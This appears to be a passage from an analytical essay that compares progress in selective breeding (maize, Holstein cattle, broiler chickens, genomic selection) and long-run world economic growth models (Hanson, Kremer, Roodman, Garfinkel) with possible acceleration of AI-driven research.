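The Illinois maize experiment fits this prediction well. Since 1896, researchers have bred some lines of maize for more protein or oil and others for less. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that protein in the high-protein line rose from 10.9% to 14.83% in at most 17 years. It had reached 32% after 100 generations, at one per year, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. If the early rise took the full 17 years, protein rose by 0.23 percentage points a year at first and 0.21 afterwards, so the pace barely changed in a century. The yearly percentage increase fell by half, from 1.8% to 0.9%, because the same gain is a smaller share of a higher level.

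US maize yields changed little before the 1930s and have risen roughly in a straight line since. Breeding explains only part of the rise, because farmers also began to use much more fertiliser. The acceleration in the 1930s, from almost no progress to a steady pace, resembles the one in computing around 1945, but computing's new pace was many times faster.

Milk yields also rose in a straight line. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, the average Holstein, the main American dairy breed, gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, an average gain of about 125 kg, or 1.5%, each year. Over the same period, the University of Minnesota kept two groups of Holsteins in the same conditions but selected only one for milk. The unselected group's yield stayed the same, which suggests that most of the national increase came from breeding rather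 than better care.

Meat chickens, or broilers, improved faster, and their improvement was closer to exponential. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains under the same conditions and weighed the birds after 56 days. One strain had not been selectively bred since 1957, another had not been since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Average gain per year since the previous strain | Yearly percentage |
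|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | – | – |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 43 g | 3.3% |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 89 g | 3.2% |

Progress doubled in speed when measured in grams but was almost constant as a percentage, with weight doubling about every 22 years. This is consistent with the equation because heavier strains also vary more in grams, so σ increased as the birds got heavier.

Other measures of the same chickens improved more slowly. A broiler from 2001 weighed about 1.8 kg at 32 days, while a 1957 bird needed more than 100 days to reach that weight, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*. The time to reach a fixed weight fell at least threefold in 44 years, or about 2.6% a year. The feed needed for each kilogram of growth over 56 days fell by a third between the 1957 and 2005 strains, from 2.85 kg to 1.92 kg, or 0.8% a year, according to figures in *Managing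 broiler production challenges at high altitude*.

Even this is extremely fast by the standards of natural selection. If the standard deviation of a chicken's weight is about 15% of the average, and birds breed at about one year old, broilers' weight changed by roughly 10 standard deviations in 48 generations (about 0.2 haldanes). Human brain size took some 120,000 generations to change that much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the average for brains covers three million years that include pauses and reversals, but this can hardly explain a 2,500-fold gap.

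Selective breeding is extremely slow by the standards of AI. Breeders took 48 years to make chickens 4.6 times as heavy, while the price of a given science score from the best-value open AI models recently fell by the same factor in one year. Feed per kilogram is probably the fairer comparison, since it also measures the input needed for a fixed result, and it improved even more slowly than weight. Of the technologies covered so far, aircraft speed improved at similar yearly rates in its slower decades.

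### Shorter generations in dairy cattle

Cattle are much harder to improve than chickens. A hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a rooster closer to 1,000, whereas a cow may have only one calf, so farmers can't be very selective about which cows they breed from. Bulls can have many more offspring, but they give no milk, so breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters were giving milk before deciding whether to use him widely. By then he was at least five years old.

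Genomic selection replaces most of this wait with a prediction from DNA. Geneticists start with animals that have both DNA and performance records, and estimate how much each of about 79,000 small DNA differences raises or lowers a trait such as milk yield. They can then add up these effects for a newborn calf. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009 (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022, *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*). Within a few years, most of the bulls farmers used for breeding had a DNA evaluation but no milking daughters.

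Generations became much shorter as a result. The average time from the birth of a Holstein bull's maternal grandfather to the bull's own birth, which is two generations, fell from 10.5 years to four, according to *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* in Hoard's Dairyman.

Wiggans and Carrillo write that genomic selection doubled the rate of genetic gain, mainly by halving the generation interval. They measure gain in net merit, an estimate of how much lifetime profit an animal's genes are worth. The net merit of Holstein bulls on the market rose by $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and has risen by $85 a year since, 2.1 times as fast. But it had risen by only $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, so the pace had already tripled before DNA evaluations could have had much effect. A comparison going back to 2000 would wrongly attribute that earlier speed-up to genomic selection.

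Official figures for cows show how much the speed-up depends on the trait. The older figures in the table come from USDA, the US agriculture department, and the newer ones from *April 2025* (2025) by CDCB, the council that now runs the evaluations. The figures compare Holsteins born five years apart. Each figure is the improvement a cow passes on to her offspring, which is half the cow's own genetic improvement.

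| Trait | Born 2000 to 2005 | Born 2015 to 2020 | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 417 lb | 752 lb | 1.8 |
| Protein | 14 lb | 29 lb | 2.1 |
| Fat | 15 lb | 44 lb | 2.9 |
| Productive life | 0.6 months | 2.31 months | 3.9 |

Shorter generations alone would have sped up improvement in all four traits equally. Breeders probably also changed how much weight they gave each trait. DNA evaluations can also be more accurate than older methods for traits such as productive life, because a cow's own record becomes available late and depends heavily on luck and care.

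The factor of 1.8 for milk is also partly due to a slow baseline. The newer figure implies that better genes add about 136 kg a year to a cow's yield, compared with an average increase in yield of 125 kg a year between 1964 and 2004. The older number includes any benefit from better feeding, so genetic progress has sped up by more than this comparison suggests, but milk yield itself is not improving at an unprecedented rate.

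Halving the generation interval doesn't always double the yearly genetic gain. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared French bulls of three breeds before and after genomic selection. The generation interval fell by a factor of 1.7 in Montbéliarde cattle, 1.9 in Normande and 2 in Holstein, but yearly gains rose by only 50%, 71% and 33%, respectively. Each Holstein generation brought about a third less progress than before. A likely reason is that predictions from DNA can be less accurate than those based on the milk records of many daughters. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, halving the interval raises the yearly gain by a third.

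### What limits the pace

Dairy breeders can't halve the generation interval again by the same method. Wiggans and Carrillo say the age of bulls' parents is near the biological minimum, and the shortest time for two generations is already two years and eight months, according to Hoard's Dairyman. Half of that would be 16 months, but two pregnancies alone take 18 months. Genomic selection therefore sped up cattle breeding but did not make it keep accelerating.

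Shorter generations can also use up genetic variation sooner. In a closed population, the share of the genetic variance that remains after t generations is roughly

(1 − 1/(2N))^t,

where N is the effective population size, the number of randomly mating animals that would lose variation at the same speed. If N is 50, the population loses 1% per generation, and 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. Since σ is the square root of the variance, progress per generation would then be about 61% of its original value. With a five-year interval this would take 500 years, and with a 2.5-year interval it would take 250.

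Breeders can partly control this loss through their choice of parents. In a study of five local European breeds, Wageningen University & Research reports that inbreeding rates rose in two after breeders introduced genomic selection and fell in the other three. The changes didn't always coincide with the new method, so other management decisions probably also mattered.

The Illinois experiment suggests that genetic variation can last surprisingly long under selection. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes that the high lines kept improving for over 100 cycles without new plants from outside. When researchers reversed selection in the low lines at generation 48, those lines also responded quickly, so they still had plenty of variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* explains that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, none of which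 contributed more than 2%. Selection takes a long time to use up variation spread across so many small effects, and new mutations add more.

Progress in the low lines eventually stopped for other reasons. Maize needs some protein to live, and the low-oil line had so little oil left that researchers could no longer measure differences between plants. Similarly, an AI benchmark can't measure differences between models when they all score close to zero.

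Broilers may be approaching a limit too. They now reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in 34 to 35 days. A bird growing at the apparent biological maximum would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner, according to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*. If that is right, the long run of 3% annual gains can't continue much longer, whatever methods breeders use.

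Selecting hard for one trait can also damage others. While milk yields rose from 1964 to 2004, Holsteins' fertility fell at a nearly constant rate, and by 2004 a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive. In a modern broiler strain, the main breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of body mass at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a strain unselected since the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Muscles have outgrown the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen, which can make birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly. Fast growth doesn't inevitably cause heart failure, but a bird that takes 56 days to reach slaughter weight would need 27% more feed energy.

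### How far the comparison with AI goes

Breeders and AI developers both improve what they measure, sometimes at the expense of what they don't. Holstein breeders responded by measuring more traits. Official US evaluations now cover over 50, including fertility and several diseases, and productive life is improving almost four times as fast as in the early 2000s. Developers might similarly improve AI's judgement by finding a way to score it, but it is much harder to assess whether a research plan was wise than to record whether a cow is pregnant.

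Genomic selection also resembles the use of small experiments in AI. A breeder predicts a bull's value from his DNA instead of waiting for his daughters, and a developer tests an idea on a small model instead of waiting for a long training run. Either shortcut helps only if its predictions remain accurate. According to the equation for genetic gain, a test that takes half as long but is half as accurate brings no benefit. Breeders also need new performance records to update their predictions, because chromosomes exchange pieces over the generations, which weakens the link between a DNA marker and the useful gene near it. AI developers may likewise have to keep checking their small experiments against large models.

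The speed-up in net merit, 2.1, is close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. In cattle it came mostly from removing one long delay, which can only be done once. Part of Anthropic's speed-up could also be a one-time gain, because once AI has cut the programming time for an experiment to almost nothing, further improvements in its coding can't save much more.

Like DNA sequencing and disks, selective breeding lacks the feedback that AI might have, because a better chicken doesn't help anyone breed the next one. If anything, faster growth makes breeding harder. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes growth and reproduction as negatively correlated, and breeders have to restrict the feed of parent birds that carry the genes for rapid growth. AI might remove several delays in its own development one after another, whereas cattle breeders waited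 decades for other industries to remove one, with tools such as cheap DNA chips and faster computers.

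## World economic growth

Better crops, faster aircraft and cheaper computers all add to gross world product, the total value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. It is the broadest available record of technology because it includes slow-moving technologies as well as fast ones and weights each by what people pay for it. Gross world product grew about 37-fold over the twentieth century, an average of 3.7% a year, or one doubling every 19 years. That is only slightly faster than the growth in broiler chickens' weight, but it is extremely fast compared with economic growth over most of history, so some people see the world economy as the best evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

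### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of exponential growth "modes", each much faster than the last. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures are essentially population estimates, mostly from DeLong (1998), who combined them with estimates of income per person.

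To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, Hanson used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where C is total output and a sets how sudden the change is. With a = 1, the two outputs simply add up. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, while an a close to zero makes the transition very slow. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

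| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

The odd-looking date for industry follows from the slow transition, which in this model was only half complete in 2020. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well. It splits industry into a mode that doubles every 58 years, dominant from 1730, and one that doubles every 15 years, dominant from 1903.

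The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brings a similar jump, the economy will double about every two weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might happen, excluding dates that had already passed, range from 2067 to 2120.

Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the forecast depends heavily on how one models them. With the four-exponential version, the next doubling time could be between 18 days and four years. The industrial mode also seems to be arriving more slowly than Hanson's preferred model implies. Halfway through a transition, the economy should grow at about half the new mode's rate, doubling every 12 to 13 years around 2020. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, although that figure comes from a different data series.

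### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why growth might have sped up. He assumes, like Thomas Malthus, that better technology feeds more people, so population grows until average income falls back to its old level. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everybody can use all of these inventions, and each takes the same effort to invent however many people use it.

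In the simplest version, output is

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α),

where A is technology, p is population, T is land and α is the share of output that goes to labour. Since land is fixed and income always returns to the same level, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is how inventive each person is, so

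growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α).

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, population becomes infinite after 2,000 years.

The historical estimates roughly fit this pattern. By Kremer's figures, world population took at least 95,000 years to double before 10,000 BC, about 1,900 years to double between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about 950 years to double between the year 1 and 1600. In the 1960s it was growing fast enough to double in 34 years.

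Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut five regions off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia. Tasmania lacked even boomerangs and bone needles, and the last people on tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so population may not be the reason. The simple model also predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, but the estimate Kremer uses is 0.36.

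### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of this kind and predicted, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve required the population growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

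Kremer's fuller model accounts for this. Technology can keep improving faster, but there is a limit to how quickly people can have children. Once population can't keep up with technology, income per person rises. At first, higher income makes population grow faster because fewer people die young. At high incomes, it slows population growth because parents' time becomes more valuable and they have fewer children. Extra output then raises income per person instead of population, so it no longer leads to more inventors.

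An equation proposed by the economist Charles Jones shows what this does to technology:

yearly improvement in A = g·p^ψ·A^φ,

where ψ is how strongly more people speed up research, and φ is how much existing technology helps or hinders it. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate ψn/(1 − φ). Kremer's rough estimates are 1.2 for ψ and 0.4 for φ, so technology grows twice as fast as population. With 1% more people each year, it improves by 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth gradually falls towards zero. A larger share of people can go into research for a while, but that share can't exceed 100%.

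### An explosion in 2047

Roodman asked what the long record of world output implies if the old pattern continues. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the core of the model is

growth rate = s·y^B,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks such as plagues, whose effects carry over into later growth. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the economy then raises its growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last.

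Taken literally, the model predicts that output will probably become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years, with about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that it never does. Random shocks matter a great deal over longer periods. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BC, output became infinite by 3000 BC in one run but still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the result shows that the world economy is unstable. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. If output instead funds more of everything, including research, growth accelerates. Doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology too quadruples it. The economy can then invest four times as much as before, which triples every input and makes output nine times as large.

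The instability can also lead to a collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations, which included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output soared and then crashed.

His own tests reveal problems with a smooth curve. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, so nineteenth-century growth looks like a break with the past. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted. Extending the actual doubling from 2000 to 2019 with B = 0.55 would put the explosion around 2060 instead of 2047.

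### Guesses about the distant past

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson also calls the data on early eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias).

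Paul Christiano, who finds continuous acceleration more plausible, showed in a reply to Garfinkel how much the evidence depends on a guess about the population in the year 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before that. It clearly grew far less, so growth must have sped up. But if more people were alive in the year 1 than historians think, and the population only doubled by 1500, that rate implies 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. Kremer's figures, corrected in this way, give an actual increase of about 50-fold. Because the data are so uncertain, that difference is too small to preserve most of the evidence for an acceleration before 1500.

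Garfinkel thinks a few separate changes explain the record at least as well. Early farmers produced more mainly by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping draft animals, and inventions may have mattered less than Kremer assumes. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably raised Old World populations after 1500, which could happen only once. Industrial economies then had fossil fuels, organised research and far more educated people. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to population up to 1700, the exponent that Roodman calls B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady exponential growth.

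Roodman replies that the exponent doesn't have to be 1, as it is in Kremer's model, because any value above 0 leads to an explosion. That is correct, but Garfinkel's range includes 0, and Roodman's higher estimate relies on data that include the industrial revolution. On either view, growth has accelerated over the past few centuries, but the data can't show whether this continued an older trend.

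More recent data are much better, and they show no acceleration since the middle of the twentieth century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century was far below the long-run trend. World output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which implies growth of 3.7% a year, the same as the twentieth-century average. It has kept up this pace for over a century, and has never grown faster for so long. Part of this growth comes from poorer countries such as China catching up, which can't continue forever.

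In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity does not grow exponentially even in normal times. He finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly declines. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This supports Garfinkel's picture of occasional steps, but it also shows that growth has sped up more than once. Garfinkel accepts that another jump is more likely than not, judging only by how often growth has jumped before.

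### Researchers that can be copied

AI could restore the link between economic output and new ideas that falling birth rates broke. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the old loop, in which more ideas led to more output, which led to more people, who then had more ideas. AI systems that do research could take the place of the extra people. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than 20 years, and richer parents don't have more children, but a company with more money can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system straight away. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

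Whether the restored loop would accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much of the economy AI can take over. Suppose output pays for both AI workers and machines, but some inputs, such as land, stay fixed. In a model like Kremer's, growth accelerates if

ψ/(1 − φ) > γ,

where γ is the share of output that goes to the fixed inputs. The left-hand side is the returns to research. For AI software on a fixed stock of chips, it has to exceed 1, but an economy that can also build more chips and factories needs much less. Kremer's estimates give 2. If land is the only fixed input and receives 10% of output, growth accelerates easily.

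Recent work suggests that the returns to research may be much lower. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again find that productivity rises by constant amounts, and that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than exponential growth. Their result concerns past productivity, when nobody could copy researchers, so it doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does limit estimates of how much extra research achieves. Suppose research effort grows 4% a year while productivity rises in constant steps, currently equal to 1% a year. If ψ is 1, φ must be −4, and the returns to research are only 0.2.

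That is still above 0.1, so growth would accelerate, but very slowly. Each doubling of AI workers and machines would raise the growth rate by about 6%, compared with more than 60% under Kremer's estimates. If people still had to do work that earned half of all income, that work would limit growth as land does. The fixed share would then be about 0.6, and with returns of 0.2, growth wouldn't accelerate.

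The disagreement is therefore mostly about numbers that nobody has measured well. Economists can estimate the returns to human research from past data, but they can't yet observe an economy in which AI does most of the work.

Such a change would show up late in world output. If an automated sector doubles every year but makes up 0.1% of the economy, it adds just 0.1 percentage points to world growth. After seven years at that pace, it would make up more than a tenth of the economy and add over 10 points.
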